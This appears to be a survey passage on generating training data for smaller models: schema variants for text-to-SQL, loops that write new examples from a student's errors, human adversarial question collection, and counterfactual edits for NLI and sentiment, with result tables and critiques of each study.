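### Fixing one kind of change at the expense of others

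To find out which variants mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained Code Llama on several other mixtures. They scored these models on whether their queries used the right tables. The score combines the share of a query's tables that were correct with the share of the correct tables that the query included. It doesn't measure the rest of the query, so it is usually much higher than execution accuracy.

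| Change in the test schema | Original examples | Originals with irrelevant tables | All answerable variants | Answerable and unanswerable variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.77 | 87.65 | 90.42 | 82.98 |
| Rename columns | 85.28 | 81.90 | 85.07 | 80.20 |
| Add tables | 57.88 | 88.01 | 89.50 | 88.78 |
| Split tables | 71.99 | 67.27 | 81.55 | 81.07 |
| Merge tables | 85.29 | 83.56 | 87.03 | 82.18 |

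Training with irrelevant tables was enough to fix the problem with added tables, but it lowered the score for every other kind of change, including a drop from 71.99 to 67.27 for split tables. This is fairly direct evidence of narrowing, but the irrelevant tables seem to have been added to the original examples rather than to extra copies. If so, the student no longer trained on any schema without them, and the losses may come from replacing the original data rather than from adding new data.

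A student trained with column-level variants but no table-level ones scored 58.94 on added tables, compared with 88.95 for a student trained on both kinds. Its score was almost the same as that of a student trained on no variants at all. The student learned almost nothing about irrelevant tables from tens of thousands of examples with added, removed and renamed columns. It was, however, about one point better at choosing columns when the test changed only columns.

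Adding unanswerable examples caused the largest loss on the original schemas, from 90.42 to 82.98. The student now refused 7.8% of the questions it could have answered. But it also correctly refused about 84% of the unanswerable ones, which training only on answerable questions would not teach it to do. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often users ask for data that the database doesn't contain. Nearly a fifth of the training examples ended in a refusal, which is probably far more than most users would need.

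The student may also have learned to refuse for the wrong reason. The unanswerable examples often lack a table, so a schema with few tables could have become a cue for refusing. This would be consistent with the student refusing only 0.4% of answerable questions when the schema had extra tables, and 0.3% when tables were split. Nobody tested this, but one way would be to replace a necessary table with an irrelevant one.

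### Irrelevant columns

Irrelevant parts of a real schema are easy to get as training material because they require no generator and the gold SQL stays correct. *JOLT-SQL* (Song, Zan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train a student that first selects the columns it predicts are relevant and then writes the SQL from those. The selection is deliberately broad, so the student has to handle some irrelevant columns.

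They therefore mixed irrelevant columns with the necessary ones during training. Choosing the irrelevant columns at random raised the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on BIRD from 58.6% to 59.6%. Favouring those the student was most likely to select by mistake raised it to 60.4%. On Spider, the corresponding scores were 86.1%, 86.4% and 87.0%. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2025) also adds random irrelevant columns for the same reason.

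Confusing columns beat random ones by only about 12 of BIRD's 1,534 questions. But unlike most of the gains in EvoSchema, this one appears on the ordinary benchmark questions, and using confusing columns added less than a tenth to the training time.

### Tests that share the training data's changes

EvoSchema tests the students on databases they did not see in training, but it changed the training and test databases with the same procedure, and the same language models suggested most of the new names in both sets. The main results therefore measure robustness only to the kinds of change that the students were trained on. The student trained without table-level variants is the closest thing to a test on an unfamiliar kind of change, and it showed almost no transfer.

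Li and colleagues found much the same with an older student, RATSQL. They count an answer as correct if the parts of the query match the gold SQL. By this measure, RATSQL scored 69.8% on Spider's development questions and 44.7% after they changed the schemas. Adding one variant with different gold SQL for every five original examples raised the second score to 67.2% and left the first almost unchanged at 70.1%. Variants that kept the original gold SQL raised the second score only to 45.2%. So a student can train on many new schemas and learn little if none of them requires it to write a different query.

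A test is more independent when people choose the column names themselves. For *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), annotators spent 253 hours renaming and adding columns by hand to create a test called ADVETA. The training variants came from a separate, automatic process that predates the use of large language models for this task. It searched 600,000 web tables for ones similar to the original and collected column names with related meanings, along with synonyms from a dictionary.

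An NLI model then scored how strongly the old and new names implied each other in each direction. If both scores were at least 0.65, the new name could replace the old one. If both were 0.45 or lower, it could become an additional column. The process discarded the rest. For a student's "semester", "school term" scored 0.94 and 0.71 and counted as a replacement, while "age" scored 0.05 and 0.21 and counted as a new column. "Academic year" also narrowly qualifies as a replacement for "semester", though it means something else.

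On Spider questions with renamed columns, a student called ETA scored 27.6% when trained without variants and 35.8% with them. Skipping the NLI model removed most of that gain, leaving the score at 29.8%. On added columns, training with variants raised the score from 39.9% to 50.6%, but the annotators had picked these columns from a list produced by the same search. Accuracy on the original schemas fell from 70.8% to 69.8%.

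On WikiSQL, a set of questions about single tables, a different student improved from 27.2% to 69.2% on renamed columns. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference from Spider to the subjects of the databases, which overlap much more between training and testing in WikiSQL. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they trained and tested Code Llama on the same BIRD databases. The benefit of variants for choosing columns grew from 0.4 to 1.6 points on renamed columns and from 1.5 to 3.3 on merged tables, but it shrank for added and split tables. An organisation that only needs to query its own database could therefore do better by generating variants of that database than of public ones.

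Training on changed columns also helped with reworded questions, raising ETA's score on Spider-Syn's synonym questions from 50.6% to 60.4%. This makes sense because renaming a column and rewording a question both break the match between the question's words and the schema's. Merging two tables causes a different problem, so there is less reason to expect that training on merged tables would help with reworded questions.

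### Variants built from one conceptual model

When GPT-4 merges two tables, the result may not hold exactly the same information as the originals. Kanchinadam and colleagues avoid this by generating every schema from a single entity-relationship model, which describes the things in a domain and how they are connected but doesn't specify any tables. Their model of a social media site includes accounts, some of which belong to creators, some of whom are streamers. It also includes live streams and the clips people make from them.

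Fixed rules turn the model into ten schemas. One schema keeps all accounts in a single table with a column for account type, while another has a separate table for each type. A list of tags or video qualities can be one column or a table of its own, and a connection between two things can be a foreign key or a table. The program then puts the same artificial data into all ten schemas, so a question about that data has the same correct answer in each.

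Kanchinadam and colleagues did not write gold SQL. They gave four large language models 15 questions for each of two domains and measured how often a model's queries for two different schemas returned the same result:

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail questions were less ambiguous and some of the models were newer, which probably explains the higher agreement. Even the newer models, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the latest. When the prompt for the retail questions included the conceptual model and an explanation of how the schema represented it, overall disagreement fell to about 10%.

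Many of the errors involve categories that one schema stores in separate tables and another marks with a column value. When live streams shared a table with other live content, Claude counted everything in the table and returned about 2,000 extra records. In another case, the schema had a table for streamers but none for creators in general, and the query counted only streamers, finding 1,480 creators instead of 2,843.

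Some disagreements are less clearly errors. When asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude included streams with no clips under one schema and left them out under another. The question allows both readings, but a user would still want the same answer regardless of the table layout. Errors can also go unnoticed, because two queries that are wrong in the same way count as consistent.

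Kanchinadam and colleagues suggest using such variants to train models, but they haven't tried it. The main advantage is that the gold SQL would be much easier to check. Someone could write and verify a query for the simplest schema, and then require the query for every other schema to return the same result. This check would catch a rewritten query that counts patients twice, as long as the data include a patient with several records.

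The guarantee covers only changes the rules can make, which are mostly to layout. Real databases also gain and lose columns, and the meanings of their names change over time. Training Code Llama on column changes taught it little about handling added tables, so a student model trained only on equivalent schemas would probably still need separate training on these other changes.

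## Writing questions that the student model gets wrong

Rewording questions or merging tables trains the student on changes chosen in advance, whether or not it has trouble with them. Training examples can instead be based on the student's own mistakes. Song and colleagues did this on a small scale by training on the irrelevant columns that their student was most likely to select. A generator can go further and write new questions around each mistake.

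Suppose a user asks for the youngest singer, and the student model sorts in the wrong direction because the table stores birth years instead of ages. The generator could write a question that poses the same difficulty in a different setting, such as asking for the longest-serving employee in a table of hiring dates.

### The loop, step by step

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

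1. Train the student on the seed examples.
2. Have the student answer the same seeds, and keep those it gets wrong.
3. Show each of these to the generator with its correct answer, and ask for one new example that tests the same idea with different content.
4. Add the new examples to the training set, train a fresh copy of the original student on all of it, and return to step 2.

GPT-3.5 wrote new training examples for the student, Llama-2-7B, over ten rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student reached 23.7% accuracy with 100 seed examples and 471 new ones written in rounds, but only 16.3% when GPT-3.5 wrote 490 new examples all at once.

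Lee and colleagues had the generator write variants only of seed examples the student got wrong, not of generated ones, because some generated examples contained logical errors that further variants would spread, and because the training set would grow much faster. If the student always gets a share p of the examples wrong, n seeds grow to n(1 + jp) examples after j rounds when the generator writes variants only of seeds, but to n(1 + p)^j when it can write variants of every example. With 100 seeds, ten rounds and half the answers wrong, that is 600 examples or about 5,800. When they allowed variants of every example on GSM8K, the generator wrote 4,302 new examples instead of 471, and accuracy fell to 18.3%.

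They also compared the loop with other ways of adding a similar number of examples:

| Added to the seeds | GSM8K, 100 seeds | CaseHOLD (legal questions), 100 seeds | TREC (question types), 60 seeds | SST-2 (film reviews), 20 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 52.9% |
| Copies with random word changes | 15.2% | 62.2% | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| ChatGPT-style rewordings of all seeds | 18.1% | 63.4% | 32.8% | 88.1% |
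| More real examples | 19.9% | 37.1% | 89.2% | 72.9% |
| Variants of the student's errors | 23.7% | 64.5% | 78.8% | 92.7% |

Variants of the errors beat the other artificial examples every time, but most of the gain has little to do with targeting errors. On CaseHOLD, copies with random word changes more than doubled the student's accuracy and helped much more than real examples did, even though they contain no new legal questions. With so few seeds, the student may simply have needed more training. The gains were smaller with more seeds. Starting from all 7,473 GSM8K training examples, the loop added 14,925 more and raised accuracy from 36.0% to 41.2%. Every test came from the same dataset as the seeds, so these results measure only in-distribution accuracy.

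Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, isolated the effect of targeting by keeping the generator and the number of new examples fixed and changing only how they chose the seeds. They used four reasoning tasks, each with a different student of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Choosing seeds that the student got wrong worked about as well as the best method on three of the tasks. On the fourth, GSM8K, where Lee and colleagues had reported a clear gain, it did much worse than choosing seeds at random. Kessler and colleagues don't explain why. Their most reliable rule was to choose the seeds whose answers the student was least sure of.

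They also found that a variant's difficulty was only weakly related to its seed's. The generator may simplify a problem as well as complicate it, so a hard seed often doesn't lead to a hard variant. Batches of harder seeds did produce harder batches of variants on average, so targeting works for a whole training set but not reliably for a single mistake.

### People trying to fool the student

A student can improve on its old errors and still be easy to fool with new questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to fool their student, which answers questions about a passage by selecting a phrase from it. The researchers had 30,000 training questions that people had written to fool one of three earlier models, and they wanted many more in the same style.

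Their generator, BART, is tiny by today's standards and needed training for the job. It was one part of a pipeline with four stages:

1. Choose a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Have a separate model mark phrases that could be answers.
3. Have BART write a question for each phrase, after training it on the adversarial questions and 10,000 ordinary ones.
4. Have six question-answering models, trained from different random seeds, vote on the answer.

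If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, the pipeline keeps the question unchanged. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, that answer becomes the new label. The pipeline discards the remaining questions. Unlike LLM2LLM, it doesn't use the current student's errors, and the vote favours questions that most of the six models can answer. The questions are adversarial mainly because they imitate ones that fooled earlier models.

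The student, RoBERTa, trained first on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written ones, both ordinary and adversarial. It then faced a strong test, because crowd workers wrote new questions for it. Each worker was randomly assigned one of several students and earned a bonus for each valid question it got wrong. Workers fooled the student trained with generated questions 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for one trained only on human-written questions.

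Accuracy also rose on nine of twelve question-answering datasets, although one of the twelve was SQuAD, the source of the student's ordinary training questions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial style from the effect of having more training questions, so adding ordinary generated questions might have had a similar effect.

When Bartolo and colleagues added another 1.5 million generated questions, about other Wikipedia passages, to the student's training data, people fooled it 12.3% of the time, more often than the student trained on fewer generated questions. Average accuracy on six of the twelve datasets rose from 55.4% to 56.2%, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62.3% to 58.1%, below the 62.7% of the student trained without generated questions.

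Generated questions were a poor substitute for human-written ones. On a test of questions that had fooled BERT, an older model, a student trained only on 87,598 unfiltered generated questions scored 44.1, while one trained on the human-written questions scored 65.3. The score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Filtering the generated questions and using a larger set of 380,785 reduced the gap to 6.6 points.

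### Whether one model's errors make good training data

A training set built from one model's errors contains many examples of what that model finds hard. These examples may have little in common with what users ask or what other models find hard. They may also no longer match the student's weaknesses after it has been retrained.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised trial to test whether adversarial data is useful. People wrote all the questions, so the trial tests the effect of targeting a model's mistakes without the flaws of machine-written questions. Kaushik and colleagues gave every worker passages from the same pool and asked for five questions about each. Some workers earned a bonus for fooling BERT, others for fooling another model, and the rest had no model to fool.

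They built two training sets from the questions written by workers in the BERT group. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of the workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled it. A third set contained ordinary questions. All three had 11,330 questions, with the same number for each passage. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers after training on each set combined with 23,100 existing questions. The averages give equal weight to the twelve datasets that Bartolo and colleagues used.

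| Added questions | RoBERTa, earlier adversarial test | RoBERTa, average of twelve datasets | BERT, average of twelve datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7% | 46.6% | 20.2% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 25.2% | 42.2% | 29.3% |
| Random questions from the same workers | 24.6% | 47.0% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 16.1% | 47.7% | 35.4% |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT made RoBERTa much better at an adversarial test but worse on the twelve datasets than if it had trained on no new questions. Saparina and Lapata found the same pattern with one-instruction rewrites, but here it appeared over a much wider range of independent questions. BERT started from a far lower level and gained from all three sets, but it gained least from the questions that had fooled it, so a mismatch between the two models cannot be the whole problem.

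The random sample of questions from the same workers did almost as well as the successful questions on the adversarial test and caused no overall loss for RoBERTa. Trying to fool a model seems to lead people to write useful questions, but keeping only the successful ones distorts the set. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about them rarely fooled it and became a smaller share of the set, like the rare query type in the earlier illustration.

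Part of the loss could also come from questions labeled with wrong answers, which can seem to fool a model. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the trial can't separate the effect of wrong answers from that of the change in question types.

### Many rounds against an improving model

BERT stayed the same throughout that trial, so workers could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and retrained the model after each. The task was natural language inference, reduced to deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages, which let the model improve quickly. One group of workers tried to fool the retrained model, another tried to fool a version that never changed, and a third wrote statements without a model. At least three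 other people checked each example's label.

The test consisted of nearly 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial examples continued to help. By the end, the model trained on attempts to fool its successive versions scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which therefore scored about 79%. The model trained on examples aimed at the unchanging model scored between the two.

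These adversarial examples were harder and more varied than ordinary ones. They contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in an ordinary set of the same size. They also had fewer surface cues. A model given only the statement, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary examples.

Wallace and colleagues trained another model, ALBERT, on the same examples to see how much of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, the model that workers had tried to fool. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on examples written to fool RoBERTa as it improved, and 83.1% after training on ordinary ones. This advantage was about half as large as RoBERTa's. Some of RoBERTa's gain probably depended on its own quirks, although ALBERT was also the stronger model and had less room to improve.

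The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of adversarial questions and found ordinary questions more useful. Wallace and colleagues found the same in their first four rounds. Adversarial questions gained an advantage in later rounds, when each passage had hundreds of examples, far more than in a typical training set, and that advantage was measured on the same passages. On two independent inference datasets, none of the 20-round training sets made much difference. Repeated rounds therefore seem to help a student cover familiar material more thoroughly, without making it better at unfamiliar material.

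LLM2LLM usefully retests the student in every round, but only on the original seed questions. If none of them involves missing values in a database, for example, the loop has no error from which to generate questions of that kind. Wallace's workers, by contrast, could invent a new kind of statement when an old one stopped working.

### Targeting types of error

More recent methods try to generalise from the student's mistakes before writing new examples. In *Self-Error-Instruct* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the student attempts the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o describes each error in a short phrase and groups the phrases into types, which people review. GPT-4o then writes new problems from several errors of the same type at once.

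Yu and colleagues scored each new problem by putting it and its solution into the student's prompt as a worked example, then counting how many of 100 training problems the student solved with its help. Over three rounds, they generated 30,000 problems and trained on the best 1,500.

They tested the students on four other maths datasets, with 4,924 questions from Chinese and American school exams and college courses. Each question counts equally in the table. Each of the three generated sets contains 1,500 problems.

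| Training problems | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-Math | Mathstral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.6% | 19.5% | 35.8% |
| Original GSM8K and MATH problems | 18.4% | 33.2% | 32.0% |
| One new problem per error, as in LLM2LLM | 23.4% | 38.1% | 34.6% |
| New problems from errors of mixed types | 21.8% | 37.2% | 34.6% |
| New problems from errors of the same type | 23.7% | 38.9% | 36.1% |

Grouping the errors by type gave the best result for all three students, beating mixed errors by 1.5 to 1.9 points. But compared with no extra training, Llama 3 answered only 54 more questions correctly and Mathstral only 15 more, and Mathstral's gain could easily be chance. Generating one problem per error, as LLM2LLM does, lowered Mathstral's score by about 59 correct answers. The same training had raised Mathstral's score on GSM8K's own test from 80.7% to 81.4%, so the loss would not have shown up on a test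 from the same source as the seeds.

Qwen2.5-Math's large gain is less impressive than it looks. Training on only the original problems raised its score on the Chinese high-school questions from 3.9% to 38.8%, which suggests that it was learning how to present its answers more than how to solve the problems.

*LegalDrill* (2026) also separates the type of error from the case in which it occurred. It stores descriptions of a small model's mistakes in legal reasoning and combines them with new cases, so the number of training examples no longer depends on the number of original errors. The generator then deliberately writes an answer containing the mistake, as an example for the student to reject.

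Training a student on questions it gets wrong does not guarantee that it keeps its existing abilities. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) defines a targeted generator as successful if retraining the student on its data improves the student's average performance on validation datasets. A generator can meet that definition even if the student gets worse at some kinds of question.

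Yu and colleagues guard against this when they select new problems. The student had already solved half of the 100 training problems in their check, so a new problem scores badly if it fixes some errors but causes others. With Qwen2.5-Math, this worked better on most test sets than checking only against past errors. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) generates some examples from the student's errors and others from randomly chosen training examples, so the new data is not limited to what the student finds hard.

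## Making small edits that change the correct answer

A counterfactual example changes a question just enough that the correct answer changes too, whereas a rewording keeps the answer the same. For example, replacing "youngest" with "oldest" in the singer question changes only one word, but the gold SQL then has to sort by age in descending order. The generator needs only a labelled example to edit, not a record of the student's errors.

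Researchers have mostly tried this on other tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Suppose that most of the training reviews mentioning the director Christopher Nolan are positive. The student can then learn to treat "Nolan" as a sign of a positive review. Pairs like this one should prevent that:

- Nolan's new film is gripping from start to finish. (positive)
- Nolan's new film is tedious from start to finish. (negative)

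If every review that mentions Nolan has an edited twin with the opposite label, the name appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so this surface cue no longer predicts the label. The student has to rely on the words that changed, which are causal features, meaning parts of the input that determine the correct answer.

### How DISCO makes and checks its edits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, automated the editing for NLI, where the student judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first to use a model like GPT-3 to write counterfactual training data, although *CORE* (2022) had combined GPT-3 with a search for related text two months earlier. DISCO has six steps:

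1. Choose seed examples from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, favouring those that a model finds ambiguous.
2. Split the premise into phrases and replace one of them with a blank.
3. Have GPT-3 fill the blank so that the hypothesis gets a different label.
4. Repeat this for every phrase, because nobody knows in advance which ones can change the label.
5. Discard edits that copy the prompt, overlap too much with the hypothesis, or rely on common negation words.
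6. Keep an edit only if a teacher model, a larger model already trained on NLI, confirms the new label.

For the last step, the teacher estimates the probability of the new label before and after the edit:

Δ = p(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

If the probability of "contradiction" rises from 0.05 to 0.90, for example, Δ is 0.85 and the edit has probably worked.

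This produced 75,000 examples. Chen and colleagues had three people label each example in a sample of 510, and the majority agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for edits written by people. If the sample is typical, about 12,600 of the 75,000 have a wrong label. In roughly 60% of those, the edit changed the answer, but not to the intended one.

The student model was RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters. The averages below count each question equally. The robustness tests contain altered or deliberately tricky examples, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests come from two other datasets, MultiNLI and QNLI.

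| Training data | Examples | Seven robustness tests | Three OOD tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Part of SNLI, with human edits | 108,330 | 72.7% | 76.7% |
| Part of SNLI, with DISCO | 165,418 | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 74.2% | 73.3% |

The extra examples alone don't seem to explain the gain, because training on all of SNLI gave worse OOD accuracy than training on less than a fifth of it. However, the full-SNLI result comes from a single run, while the others are the best of five, which makes them look better. The teacher had also trained on MultiNLI, the source of two of the three OOD tests, so its choice of examples may have passed on some of what it learned there. But accuracy also rose from 73.4% to 77.7% on QNLI, which is not among the teacher's listed training data.

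### How one edited feature can hide another

The mechanism that makes a student ignore "Nolan" can also make it ignore words that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it contradict the premise. The word "two" appears under both labels, as "Nolan" did, so a student trained only on such pairs would give it no weight and would have no basis for rejecting the claim that three children are eating.

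Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this myopia and calculate its size for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two causal features and one surface cue all predict the label equally well in the original data. An ideal student would weight the causal features equally and ignore the cue. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between each student's weights and the ideal weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

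| Edits added to the original data | First causal feature | Second causal feature | Surface cue | Match with ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Every edit changes the first feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Every edit changes both features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half change the first, half the second | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.94 |

Editing only one causal feature removes the other causal feature along with the cue. This leaves the student further from the ideal than making no edits, unless the cue is more than about 1.4 times as strong as each causal feature, in which case the incomplete edits are better than none.

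The last row extends the model to a mixture of edits, with one edit for each original example. Both causal features keep some weight because each still agrees with the label in three quarters of the data. The cue agrees with it only half the time. After an edit, the cue and the unedited causal feature both still point to the old label, so the cue gets a small negative weight that partly cancels that feature's contribution. A single edit therefore doesn't have to change every causal feature, as long as different edits change different ones.

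### Tests with edits written by people

Joshi and He tested this with NLI edits written by crowd workers. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The columns show accuracy on four types of edited test example, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
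| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words made the student better at handling replaced words but worse at handling inserted ones, and training on inserted words had the opposite effect. After training on any of the three edited sets, the student was worse at noticing a changed number than after training on ordinary examples, as we would expect from the pizza example. Training on replaced phrases did the least damage, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other types of edit.

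The same experiment gave better results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, compared with half in the NLI experiment. The larger share of ordinary examples may have kept the student from forgetting the features that the edits didn't change, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

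Variety also helped on independent data. When Joshi and He added types of edit one at a time, while keeping the NLI training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. But when they trained RoBERTa on a larger set, made up of the available human edits and the seed examples they came from, it scored 70.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.8% for the same number of ordinary examples. BERT, a weaker model, scored about the same either way.

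Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already made a similar comparison with the same edits. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 seeds, on 8,300 seeds and edits together, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edits to the seeds improved accuracy on MultiNLI, but the ordinary examples worked just as well. The ordinary examples were also more varied, with 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the seeds and edits together and 21,500 in the seeds alone. This difference is expected, since an edited sentence repeats most of its original.

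Fan and colleagues partly disagree. Using the same human edits, they found that edited data usually gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than an equal amount of original data, for sentiment as well as NLI. The safest conclusion is that edits help when someone has a small labelled set and can't easily get more. It is much less clear whether they beat ordinary examples.

Edits can also create the surface cues they are meant to remove. An easy way to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction is to add "not", and if many editors do this, negation predicts "contradiction". Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MultiNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edits. Huang and colleagues found that training on the edited set gave worse results on one test of negation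 than training on the seeds alone. This is why DISCO's filter removes edits that rely on negation words.

Sentence structure is another feature that editors tend to leave alone. Fan and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier trained on edits made many of its errors on complicated sentences. One review calls a film predictable but says it has style and even some depth. The student trained on the original data classified this review as positive with 99% confidence, while the one trained on edits classified it as negative by a narrow margin. Training on edits seems to have made the student more sensitive to single words such as "predictable" and less sensitive to the "but" that followed.

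### Looser and more varied edits

If the problem is that small edits change too little, a generator could rewrite more of the sentence. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) did this for film reviews, using two versions of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model. One version was trained only on positive sentences and the other only on negative ones. To reverse a negative review, the positive version continues from the review's opening words and has to mention the same main things. In one example, the reviewer complained that the motorcycle was the worst part of a game. The rewrite calls it "the best part of the film, and it's a game changer", which includes the word "game" but is no longer about a game.

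Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 8,173 original sentences and several kinds of edits, repeating each experiment 30 times. The version that did best on edited reviews raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.2% on Amazon product reviews and from 77.9% to 78.8% on Twitter posts, but lowered it from 94.7% to 94.5% on Yelp reviews. Two automatic methods that make minimal edits did slightly worse on all three. But training on minimal edits written by people gave 81.3% on Twitter, so small edits are not always the weaker choice.

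It is also doubtful that looseness caused the improvement. Howard and colleagues checked 50 examples from each method and found that their looser rewrites had reversed the sentiment in 46% of cases, compared with 24% and 28% for the two minimal-edit methods. They counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, but the looser method still had far more correct labels, which alone could explain its advantage.

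A more direct test suggests the opposite. Howard and colleagues generated a pool of rewrites for each sentence, then built one training set from those closest to the original and another from those furthest from it. The closer rewrites gave slightly better accuracy on Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%) and Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%), with almost no difference on Yelp. Dropping the requirement that rewrites mention the same things also hurt performance. They conclude that some intermediate distance is best. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 raised accuracy on edited film reviews but not on Amazon.

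Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, looked for a relationship between variety and OOD accuracy in question answering. For each seed question from SQuAD, a search system found related passages and a language model wrote a new question and answer about one of them, so the generated examples are hardly edits at all. Three question-answering models helped check the results. Depending on the method, this gave about 50,000 to 70,000 usable examples for training RoBERTa-base.

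The table compares their generators with an earlier method based on T5-3B. Similarity measures how close in meaning the new questions are to their seeds, and gain is the average change in exactly correct answers on six other datasets.

| Generator | Similarity to seeds | Average OOD gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-3B (earlier method) | 0.56 | 2.94 points |
| LLaMA | 0.50 | 4.05 points |
| Alpaca | 0.50 | 1.86 points |
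| GPT-JT | 0.48 | 3.61 points |
| GPT-NeoXT | 0.45 | 4.20 points |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.41 | 2.95 points |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.41 | 4.08 points |

Every generator helped, and accuracy on SQuAD itself barely changed. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that more diverse examples give larger gains, but the table supports this only weakly. Flan-T5-XXL's questions were among the furthest from the seeds, yet they helped no more than those of the earlier method, which stayed closest. Across the seven generators, the correlation between distance and gain is only about 0.35, which could easily be chance. Sachdeva and colleagues also didn't compare against adding the same number of ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from having more questions about more passages.

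### When the generator assumes the likeliest context

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, raise an objection that applies even to fluent, correctly labelled edits. They consider edits that change a surface cue but not the correct answer. Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The prediction shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the product, so a generator rewrites each review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite, and the classifier learns to give both versions the same label.

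In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers sound positive when they dislike a product and neutral when they like it. Given a positive review, the generator writes a negative version, based on the most likely explanation, that a straightforward reviewer liked the product. It never writes the neutral version because it doesn't account for sarcastic reviewers. The student learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently.

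Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing a single context can teach a student to ignore less than considering every context would, but never more. In their example, though, the gap closes if the generator also edits neutral reviews. Only sarcastic reviewers who liked the product write neutral reviews there, and reversing their opinion produces a positive review, which links neutral reviews to the rest. The objection therefore matters most when the seeds lack a whole kind of input, which is often why people generate data. Mouli and colleagues propose writing edits for several plausible contexts, but they didn't test this or measure how often the problem occurs.

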